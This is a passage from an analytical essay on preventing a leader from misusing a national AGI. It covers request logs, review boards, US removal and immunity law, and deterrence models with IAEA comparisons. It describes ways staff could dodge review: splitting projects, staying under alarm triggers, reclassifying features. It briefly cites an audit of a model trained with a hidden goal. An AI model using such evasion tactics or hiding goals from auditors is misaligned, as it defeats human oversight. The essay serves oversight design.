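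Lawyers found both cases through ordinary checks, without a tip-off. This is encouraging for after-the-fact review, because reviewers inside the executive reported the breaches even though they involved political donors and a judge. But each search was a breach by itself, so a reviewer could compare one entry with one written standard and did not have to connect 40 entries that each looked innocent. There is also no sign that the president wanted these searches.

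The FBI set up an Office of Internal Auditing in 2020. Its audits found that 82% of sampled searches met the standard before the bureau changed its training and software, and 96% did afterwards. In May 2025 the FBI's new director, Kash Patel, closed the office and moved its work to the bureau's inspection division. No court or legislature had to approve the closure, because the bureau had created the office and could abolish it.

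The Justice Department's inspector general reported in October 2025 that compliance had greatly improved. The report also described a filter in one FBI system that let staff bring up a particular person's messages, which the bureau did not count as a search. Auditors who sampled the recorded searches could not have found these uses of the filter. The designers of an AGI log would face the same problem whenever someone added a feature and decided that using it did not count as a request.

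### Removing members of independent boards

For 90 years American law gave board members some protection from being fired by the president. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission to reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it.

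Dozens of commissions have similar for-cause removal protections, which now look weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AGI review board would have no such tradition to support protecting its members.

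A board that only reads a log and reports on officials might also argue that it does not exercise executive power. The Court described making binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as executive power, and it was referring to action against private parties. Such a board does none of this. But the majority declined to say where executive power ends, so anyone who founded such a board would risk losing in a later case.

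The ruling also did not settle whether Congress may regulate the removal of inferior officers, who work under another official rather than directly under the president. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman held that Congress still may, when he found that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed a federal prosecutor, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that in December another judge let an immigration judge's challenge to a similar dismissal go ahead. Staff who carry out the daily review may therefore have more protection from dismissal than the board members they report to.

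The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still set procedures, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote. Requiring a supermajority on an evenly balanced commission stops the president's party from acting alone, which is useful when the danger is a regulator that does too much. In the five-member example, the danger is a board that does nothing, and requiring four votes made that worse by reducing the chance of opening the log on a real lead to 9%.

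### An evaluator outside the executive

If the president can dismiss any reviewer within the executive branch, the obvious alternative is to put the reviewer outside it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues for doing this with the testing of AI models, to catch any that someone has trained to favour a particular official. Every body now able to check for this belongs to the executive. The executive also awards the AI companies' contracts and controls their export licences, so a company might bias a model without being told to.

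Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman propose that Congress create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which belongs to the legislative branch, or in a new body with similar protection. One version of their essay suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Both versions cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. Only the auditors who had the model's weights and training data found it, while the others could only send the model questions. The proposed evaluator would test models rather than read officials' requests, but the same conflict of interest arises in reviewing requests, and one body could do both jobs.

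Critics object that such a body has no proper place in the Constitution. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, makes the general point in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026): "I don't think there is such a thing as an independent agency". He argues that everything has to belong to one of the three branches. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who lost the case, replied that independence lets boards decide on the facts.

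An evaluator in the legislative branch largely avoids Burnham's objection, but its powers are limited. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed by Congress may investigate and report, as a congressional committee could, but may not enforce the law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that the head of GAO could not order budget cuts, because Congress can remove that official. So a body that Congress controls could read the log and publish its findings, but could not switch off the leader's access.

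A president would also argue that the log contains confidential advice and that Congress has no right to all of it. GAO faced this problem in 2002, when it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy policy task force. Judge John Bates dismissed the suit because GAO had not suffered the kind of injury that would let it sue, and GAO did not appeal. The evaluator would be in a much better position if the law required the system to send it encrypted entries as they were written, because the president would then have to go to court to get them back.

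The leader may still be able to choose who runs the office. GAO's head serves for 15 years, and the post has been vacant since the end of 2025. A panel of congressional leaders from both parties is supposed to recommend candidates. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* reports that Democrats on the panel said Republicans gave them less than 24 hours to submit names. In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy head of the White House budget office. GAO had found that office's refusals to spend money unlawful. Talking Points Memo's *With Democrats on the Cusp of Control* reports that at least one Republican senator objected, and the outcome was uncertain at the end of the month.

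GAO also depends on others to act on its findings. The White House has ignored its rulings on spending and says a legislative agency cannot bind the administration, as The Contrarian's *Congress Can’t Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog* reports. Congress could give an AGI evaluator two joint heads, one chosen by each party's leaders rather than nominated by the president. Either head could publish a report.

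### From a finding to Congress

In 2019 an inspector general took a complaint about a president to Congress. The case shows how little time a reviewer may have. On 25 July Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, while the White House was holding back military aid to Ukraine. White House staff moved the record of the call to a computer system for highly classified information. An intelligence officer filed a complaint on 12 August. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged it credible and urgent and sent it to his superior, the acting director of national intelligence.

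The law gave the director seven days to forward the complaint to Congress. He withheld it, relying on a Justice Department opinion that the law did not cover it because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. On 9 September Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. Two days later the White House released the aid. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he dismissed Atkinson in April.

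The committees heard of the complaint 46 days after the call, and only because Atkinson could write to them directly. A similar rule should let the reviewer of the pressure files notify the leaders of every party in the legislature at the same time, without anyone's consent. She should also tell the judges and legislators named in the files. A target who knows the board has the file can report an approach by the aide, and may be less frightened by it.

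### Suspending access

The quickest sanction would be to suspend the AGI accounts of the aide and the offices that served him. This could stop the project while others investigated, though it would not undo what had already happened. The suspension should cover only the accounts involved, since cutting off five whole offices would harm the public and give the leader a good reason to demand an end to the review.

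An American board would probably need a court's help to suspend an official's access. If suspension is an executive act, a board inside the executive branch could order it only while the president let its members keep their posts, and a board appointed by Congress could not order it at all. The law could instead let the board ask a judge for a 14-day suspension and require the judge to decide within two days. In the invented case, the application should go to a court whose judges are not among the leader's targets.

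### Impeachment

A simple majority of the House can impeach a US president, but removal takes two-thirds of the senators present. No president has been removed this way. The Senate came closest in 1868, when it voted 35 to 19 to convict Andrew Johnson, one vote short of two-thirds.

In the hypothetical legislature of 200, removing the leader by a two-thirds vote would take 134 votes, so 67 members could block it. If 60 were already loyal, the leader would need only seven more, and the offices asked about the finances of 12 undecided members. Some of the legislators who would judge the pressure files are therefore the subjects of those files. A secret ballot would make it harder for the leader to punish members for their votes, but it would also prevent voters from holding them to account.

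It also matters whether a leader keeps power during an impeachment trial. South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon 11 days after he declared martial law. The impeachment suspended his powers at once, almost four months before the Constitutional Court removed him. An impeached American president keeps every power unless the Senate convicts, and those powers would include command of a national AGI. A country that did not want to suspend all of an impeached leader's powers could at least suspend the leader's use of the AGI.

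### Prosecution, immunity and pardons

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, at least a presumption of immunity for their other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. The Justice Department also has a policy against prosecuting a sitting president.

The ruling could make a case built on the log especially hard to prosecute. Courts may not examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and the pressure files differ from an ordinary briefing mainly in the motive behind them. Prosecutors also generally may not use official acts for which a president is immune as evidence in a trial about other conduct. Even if the log proved exactly what the leader's offices had asked for, a judge might have to keep much of it from the jury.

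A prosecutor could answer that the leader compiled the files as a candidate for another term and not as part of an official duty. The rule suggested earlier, which forbids any unauthorised file on a judge whatever its purpose, would help in a case against the aide or the analysts, who have no such immunity. It would help less against the leader, because the Court also held that an act does not become unofficial just because it breaks a general law. None of this limits impeachment, in which the legislature can consider the whole log and any motive.

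The aide's lack of immunity may not matter if the leader can pardon him. A US president can pardon any federal crime once someone has committed it, even before prosecutors file charges. On 24 December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people involved in the Iran-Contra affair, including the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose trial was less than two weeks away. The trial would have examined notes that Weinberger had kept of meetings Bush attended.

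A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, and it cannot prevent or undo an impeachment. If the pressure files amounted to blackmail or bribery under the law of the judge's home state, a state prosecutor could still charge the aide. The prosecutor would need lawful access to the relevant log entries, so the log's rules should let its custodians release them to a state court. A pardoned aide can also no longer refuse to answer questions by claiming the right against self-incrimination, at least for the crimes the pardon covers, and the legislature could then call him to testify about who had asked for the files.

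## Whether late detection deters a leader seeking irreversible advantage

The aide's testimony might come a year after the leader has won the vote and the court case. By then the leader may have replaced the judges, the prosecutor and the inspector general, so that nobody who wants to punish the project still has the power to do it. A leader who expects this has little reason to fear the log, however complete it is. Such a leader might be deterred by the prospect that someone will understand the project and stop it before the advantage becomes irreversible.

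### Becker's offender and the leader

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumes that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If *Y* is the gain from the offence, *f* the money value of the punishment, *p* the probability of conviction and U a measure of how much the person values each outcome, the expected value of offending is

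EU = *p* U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) U(*Y*)

A theft that brings $1,000 and carries a $5,000 penalty stops being worthwhile for a risk-neutral thief once the chance of conviction exceeds 20%.

A state can trade the probability of conviction, *p*, against the severity of punishment, *f*. Catching people takes police and courts, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and punish those few severely. But Becker cites data on seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. In his model, this means offenders on balance like risk, so a state generally does better to keep a real chance of conviction.

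The trade is much less useful against a leader, because a democracy can only punish a former head of government so severely. More importantly, a leader who succeeds may be able to prevent a later conviction, whereas a successful burglar can still be sent to prison a year later because the courts still function. Therefore, *p* should include only the chance that the leader is stopped in time.

### A model with a deadline

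Let *G* be what the leader gains by succeeding and *S* what the leader loses if somebody stops the project in time, both compared with never starting. The project is worth

(1 − *p*) *G* − *p* *S*

to the leader. This is negative, and the threat deters, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *S*)

If a leader would gain as much from succeeding as they would lose from being stopped, a 50% chance of being stopped is enough to deter them. If they value staying in power at four times that loss, the chance must be at least 80%.

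The value of *p* depends on how fast the reviewers and those who act on their findings are. In the simplest version, the chance that they find and stop the project is the same in every week it runs. If *D* is the average delay before they stop it, and *T* is the time from the start of the project to the point of no return, then

*p* = 1 − exp(−*T* / *D*)

where exp is the exponential function. The table gives *p* for an average delay of six months, and the longest average delay that would still deter a leader whose gain is four times the loss.

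| Time to the point of no return | Chance of stopping the project if *D* is six months | Longest average delay that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 86% | 7.5 months |
| 3 months | 39% | 8 weeks |
| 2 months | 28% | 5 weeks |
| 2 weeks (half a month) | 8% | 9 days |

With a six-month delay, only the year-long project's chance of being stopped is above the 80% threshold. The pressure files took three months, and the decisive votes came soon afterwards. If *D* were 69 days, the time OpenAI took to understand what its agents had been doing, the chance of stopping a three-month project would be 73%. If it were five months, the time Korean police needed to recover the erased phone records, the chance would be 45%. Both figures are below the threshold, so neither would deter this leader, though single cases are a poor guide to an average.

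Only the ratio of *T* to *D* matters, so if the AGI lets the leader finish four times as fast, the review must also become four times as fast to remain as effective. The size of the prize matters less than one might expect. For a leader whose gain is 99 times the loss, the threshold is 99%, but the average delay for a year-long project would have to fall only from 7.5 months to 2.6.

That last result is too optimistic to rely on, because it assumes that reviewers would find every project given enough time. The inventory method described earlier missed one attack in four. If a review body missed the same share, *p* could not exceed 75% at any speed, and any leader whose gain was more than three times the loss would go ahead.

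Assuming a constant weekly chance also favors the reviewers. In the first weeks of a split project, the log contains only a handful of its requests, so reviewers have little to find. Stopping a project also takes time after it is found. If the six months are made up of an average of four months to find the project and two to act, the chance of stopping a two-month project falls from 28% to 15%, and for a two-week project from 8% to about 1%. The model also assumes the leader is indifferent to risk. People who reach the top of politics have usually taken several large risks to get there, so the real threshold may be higher.

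A leader acts on an estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If the true figure is 86% but loyal aides put it at 50%, the leader goes ahead and will probably fail, so the log protects the country without deterring the leader. A leader who believes the figure is 90% when it is really 28% is deterred by the log's reputation alone. The review body should therefore publish how many of its imitation projects it linked and how quickly, but keep its methods secret. The leader's staff could also test the reviewers by running a harmless imitation of their own and waiting to see who asks questions. Keeping early inquiries private makes that test less informative.

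### Allies who can see what the ruler is doing

In the invented legislature, the opposition can't remove the leader without votes from the leader's own side. Research on dictatorships is relevant here because a dictator's allies have no independent court to turn to and must restrain him themselves.

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a ruler who can use his position to take power from the coalition that supports him. The coalition may try to deter him by threatening a coup. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while that threat is credible, and established once the ruler has accumulated so much power that the threat is no longer credible.

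*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) examines how much a ruler's allies can see of the ruler's conduct. The ruler promises them a share of the benefits of power, but in a bad year there is nothing to share. Because the government is secretive, the allies can't easily tell whether the year was bad or the ruler is lying about a good one. Their only punishment is rebellion, which is a crude response to such doubt. When a council, party or legislature meets regularly under fixed rules, the allies get more information and can see when the ruler breaks the rules. Boix and Svolik find that ruling coalitions with such institutions last longer and survive economic downturns better.

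A log could do much the same for the leader's party. It could also clear an honest leader of false suspicion, which is one reason a leader might accept it.

An ally needs more than information to turn against a ruler, however. Suppose her share under the ruler is worth 10 and the punishment for joining a failed rebellion is a loss of 20. The rebellion succeeds only if more than half of the allies join, and she has no idea how many will, so she puts its chances at 50%. In the model, she gets whatever the challenger offers even if the rebellion fails. Loyalty is worth 5 to her on average and joining carries an expected punishment of 10, so she joins only if the offer exceeds 15. If she learns that the ruler is cheating and her share is really zero, an offer above 10 is enough. Perfect information lowers the offer she needs by only a third because she still risks punishment.

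Her fear would be smaller in a democracy, where a party can remove its leader by a vote. Still, each member may wait for someone else to call the vote. The law could require the governing party to hold a secret vote within a week of a serious finding, so that nobody has to go first. Everyone should also receive the report at the same time. *Ruling the Ruling Coalition* (Luo and Rozenas, 2023) analyses how an autocrat distributes information among his allies to preserve and consolidate power. A leader who could choose which colleagues saw the reviewers' findings would have the same tool.

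Boix and Svolik's model also locates the point of no return. If a government needs 51% of the country's power and the ruler holds 30%, the others hold 70% and could form a government without him. Once he holds more than 49%, they can't. Boix and Svolik conclude that institutions work only while the threat of rebellion is credible, and that rulers abandon them when the balance of power shifts far enough in their favour.

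A national AGI could replace the officials and soldiers on whom the leader now depends and even, as Forethought warns, the supporters who helped with a coup. The leader's colleagues might then see everything in the log but be unable to act on it. A review body should therefore report any plan to replace soldiers, police or election officials with AI under the leader's command before the plan is carried out, even if every request in it is lawful.

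### A series of small steps

Backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a leader, is a more common danger in established democracies than a sudden seizure of power, and it can end in an executive coup. Forethought describes several ways AI could make backsliding easier. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them do so. If much of the state's revenue came from taxing AI projects, the leader would depend less on ordinary taxpayers. A leader with exclusive access to a very capable system could also use it to plan the steps so that each one had an innocent explanation.

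Such steps are hard to resist when no single one does enough harm to justify removing the leader. In a simple model, a legislator in the governing party rates the harm from each step at 3 and the harm from removing her own leader, including what the other party would gain, at 10. After four steps the total is 12, and she would vote to remove the leader if she saw all four together and took them as a sign of more to come. After seven steps, the leader controls enough of the courts and the election system that her vote no longer matters.

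If the leader takes one step every two months, a report has to reach her between the eighth month and the fourteenth. A report in the third month would be accurate but would not change what she does. With an average delay of six months, reviewers would have about a 90% chance of finding the project before the fourteenth month, so slow review works best against this kind of project. But each report has to repeat the earlier findings and add to them, because if the reviewers list only what is new, she will see each step of 3 separately and never reach 12.

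The model also includes a case in which no report can help. If she fears the other party so much that removing her leader would leave her 25 worse off, she would need to see nine steps before acting, but she loses the power to act after seven. A log can correct her beliefs about the leader, but it doesn't change how much she dislikes the alternative.

### The nuclear inspectors' deadlines

For decades, nuclear inspectors have had to catch violations before a point of no return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to build weapons. Its agreements call for "timely detection" of diversion and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Cochran (2005) quotes both phrases and examines the numbers behind them in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

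The inspectors' rule is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes the worst about everything else, namely that the state has secretly built the workshops, practised on dummy material and finished all the non-nuclear parts. These were the figures in 2005:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
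|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goal for metal breaks the rule, since a state could finish the parts two or three weeks before the detection deadline. Cochran thinks the conversion estimate is about right, because the United States made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Inspectors who came once a month on unpredictable dates would arrive during a given ten-day conversion only about one time in three. In practice they came less often than the goals required, because the agency lacked money and member states resisted.

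Cochran's other complaint, which is more serious for anyone designing a log, is that the goals cover detection but not the time needed to act. Even if inspectors noticed a diversion on time, the agency's staff would have to write a report, and its board would have to consider it and refer the matter to the UN Security Council. He argues that one month is too short even for the staff and the board to finish, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. A rule for a national AGI should instead give reviewers the time until the point of no return, minus the time the legislature or the court needs to act. If the pressure files take effect after 13 weeks and the court needs three weeks, the reviewers have ten.

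The inspectors also face the accounting problem that arose with the AGI's server meters. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can't account for about 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through it. In a small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is between half a bomb's worth and a full bomb's worth each year, by the agency's measure. Cochran estimates that a state could divert a bomb's worth from a large plant in about a month without the inspectors noticing.

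What carries over best is the idea of setting a different deadline for each kind of material. The review body could rank requests by how quickly their results could become an irreversible gain:

- Attacks on military computer systems could take effect within hours, so these requests need a second approval before the AGI starts work. Reading the log afterwards would be too late.
- Plans for using emergency powers could take effect in days, and somebody outside the leader's command should see them the same day.
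- Private information about judges and legislators might take weeks or months to use, so a weekly review could be enough.
- Advice on appointments and election rules could take a year or more to pay off, and a quarterly review would usually find it in time.

Like the inspectors, the review body should assume that the rest of the project is ready, because the aide may already have four parts of a judge's file from other sources when he asks the AGI for the fifth.

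The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though the agency expects it to rise as inspectors get better at detection. The percentages in this section deserve similar caution. Unlike IAEA inspectors, who report to a body outside the country they inspect, the leader's reviewers mostly report to people the leader can threaten or replace.

### Deterring the helpers

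Even if late detection can't deter a leader, it may deter people whose help the leader needs. The aide who compiles the pressure files might gain a promotion and risk prison. If he counts the promotion as a gain of 1 and the punishment as a loss of 4, he is deterred when the chance of being stopped exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The leader's threshold is 80%. If detection takes six months on average, a two-month project has a 28% chance of being stopped, which is enough to deter the aide but not the leader. A two-week project has only an 8% chance of being stopped, so the aide would go ahead too.

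Needing several willing helpers makes the project even harder. If it takes five people who know its purpose, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 17%. Anyone who refuses could also report it.

This argument is weak because a split project needs very few people who know the plan. The analysts in the five offices can't fear punishment for a plan they have never heard of. In the invented case only the aide knew, so the leader needed one willing person instead of five. The AGI could remove the need for even that person by combining the results itself. The law could make some informed people necessary again by requiring a named official to sign for every request that combines private facts about a judge or legislator, and to state in the log what the result is for. An official who has to sign has a reason to ask about the purpose, and the written record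 gives her some protection if she refuses.

Pardons weaken the threat to helpers. Suppose that a promised pardon would remove three of the aide's four units of punishment, leaving only what a pardon does not cover, such as a charge under state law or the loss of a licence to practise law. The chance of being stopped that is needed to deter him rises from 20% to 50%, so a two-month project becomes worth the risk. The 86% chance of being stopped during a year-long project would still deter him.

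The aide also has to trust the leader's promise. A leader who is losing power may forget him or find it useful to blame him, and the Iran-Contra pardons came six years after the affair became public. The review body can compete with the leader's offer by promising leniency to only the first helper who comes forward. If two helpers know about the project, each then has to worry that the other will come forward first. A lone aide doesn't have that worry, so the review body's offer would work better if the signing rule had already involved a second person.

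### When the log makes the leader hurry

If a slow project will probably be discovered, the leader may choose a faster one, but a rushed project is more likely to fail even if nobody interferes. The figures in the first column below are invented. The other columns multiply them by the chance that nobody stops the project in time.

| Length of project | Chance it would work if left alone | Chance of success if *D* is six months | Chance of success if *D* is one month |
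|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 90% | 12% | Almost none |
| 2 months | 50% | 36% | 7% |
| 2 weeks | 10% | 9% | 6% |

If the leader loses *S* from any failure and gains *G* from success, and *G* is four times *S*, the project is worth trying when it has more than a 20% chance of success. With a six-month delay, the log deters the careful version but not the two-month one, so it mainly makes the leader hurry. With a one-month delay, every version has less than a 20% chance of success. The objection therefore weakens as the review gets faster.

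The incentive to try returns if the AGI makes rushed projects work better, which is plausible. Forethought expects AI to do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If the two-week version would work half the time, it would succeed 30% of the time even with a one-month delay, and this leader would try it. Stopping projects that fast depends mostly on gates. Reviewers may still catch a sudden final act from the log if it takes long preparation. For example, someone who plans to take over the army's computers in an afternoon may spend months looking for flaws in them.

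A leader who has already begun has a different reason to hurry. The log is proof against quiet deletion, so the evidence of what the leader has done will not go away if the leader stops. If *c* is what the leader would lose anyway by stopping now, the threat works only when

*p* > (*G* + *c*) / (*G* + *S*)

When stopping brings the full punishment, *c* equals *S* and the right-hand side is 100%, so the leader has nothing more to lose by continuing. The same formula applies to a leader who expects to be prosecuted for an older offence after leaving office. That expectation alone may lead them to start a project.

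Reducing the penalty for a project that the leader abandons would help. If that penalty were a quarter of *S*, the threshold in the running example would fall from 100% to 85%. But a leader could then start a project, watch for signs that the reviewers had noticed, and take the lower penalty by stopping if they had. A reasonable compromise is to offer the lower penalty only to a leader who discloses the whole project before an inquiry opens.

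An inspector general who announces that her report will appear in six weeks tells the leader exactly how much time is left to secure an irreversible advantage. She should give notice only when somebody is ready to act the same day.

### Shorter cycles, alarms and suspension

The timing of reviews can matter as much as their number. If the review body reads the log at the end of each quarter, the leader's staff can start a two-month project the day after and finish before the next review. If it reads the log once a quarter on a random date, it has up to a two in three chance of looking while the project is running.

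More frequent reviews help if each one has an independent chance of noticing something. Eight such weekly reviews, each with a 20% chance of catching a two-month project, would together catch it 83% of the time. If the same reviewer applied the same test each week and missed the project for the same reason, eight reviews would do little better than one. The review body should therefore rotate its staff, change its questions, and have different AI models read the log in different weeks.

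Automatic alarms can cut the time to find a project from months to minutes. In the earlier example, with four months to find a project and two to act, a perfect alarm would leave only the two months to act. The chance of stopping a three-month project would then be 78%, just short of the leader's threshold, and the chance of stopping a two-week project would be 22%. To raise these chances further, people would have to act faster. If an alarm has a fixed trigger, the leader's staff can also stay just below it, for example by collecting only three components of each file when a fourth would set it off, so the trigger should vary without notice.

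The account suspensions proposed earlier are quick because they need only grounds for suspicion, but a single 14-day suspension adds little if the work then resumes. With an average delay of six months, it would lengthen a three-month project by about half a month and raise the chance of stopping it from 39% to 44%. The suspension therefore has to last until the inquiry ends, with a judge renewing it.

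If an alarm and a judge together took ten days on average to impose such a suspension, it would almost always come in time for a three-month project, and 75% of the time for a two-week project. If a single reviewing model misses one project in four, those chances fall to about 75% for the three-month project and 56% for the two-week one, and the leader in the running example would still go ahead with either. If two such models work independently and either can raise the alarm, the chances rise to about 94% and 71%, which would deter the leader from the three-month project but not the two-week one.

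This approach produces more false alarms. A suspension should apply only to accounts whose results reach the leader's staff, and it should block only requests about the people named in the alarm, so that the tax-policy office can continue its other work. A judge should also be able to lift the suspension within days if the office produces an authorization that predates the requests.

Suspending accounts does nothing about the files the aide already holds, and it alerts him that someone has noticed. He might approach the judges that same evening. The review body should therefore warn the people named in the files as soon as the accounts close, and ask the court and the legislature to postpone the decisions the files were meant to influence. Postponement delays the point of no return, which helps the reviewers as much as a proportional increase in their speed. Some constitutions already require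 such a delay. Sweden's parliament, for example, has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Under that rule, a leader who frightened enough legislators into supporting an amendment in the fourth month would have to keep them frightened until after the election, while the reviewers continued reading the log.
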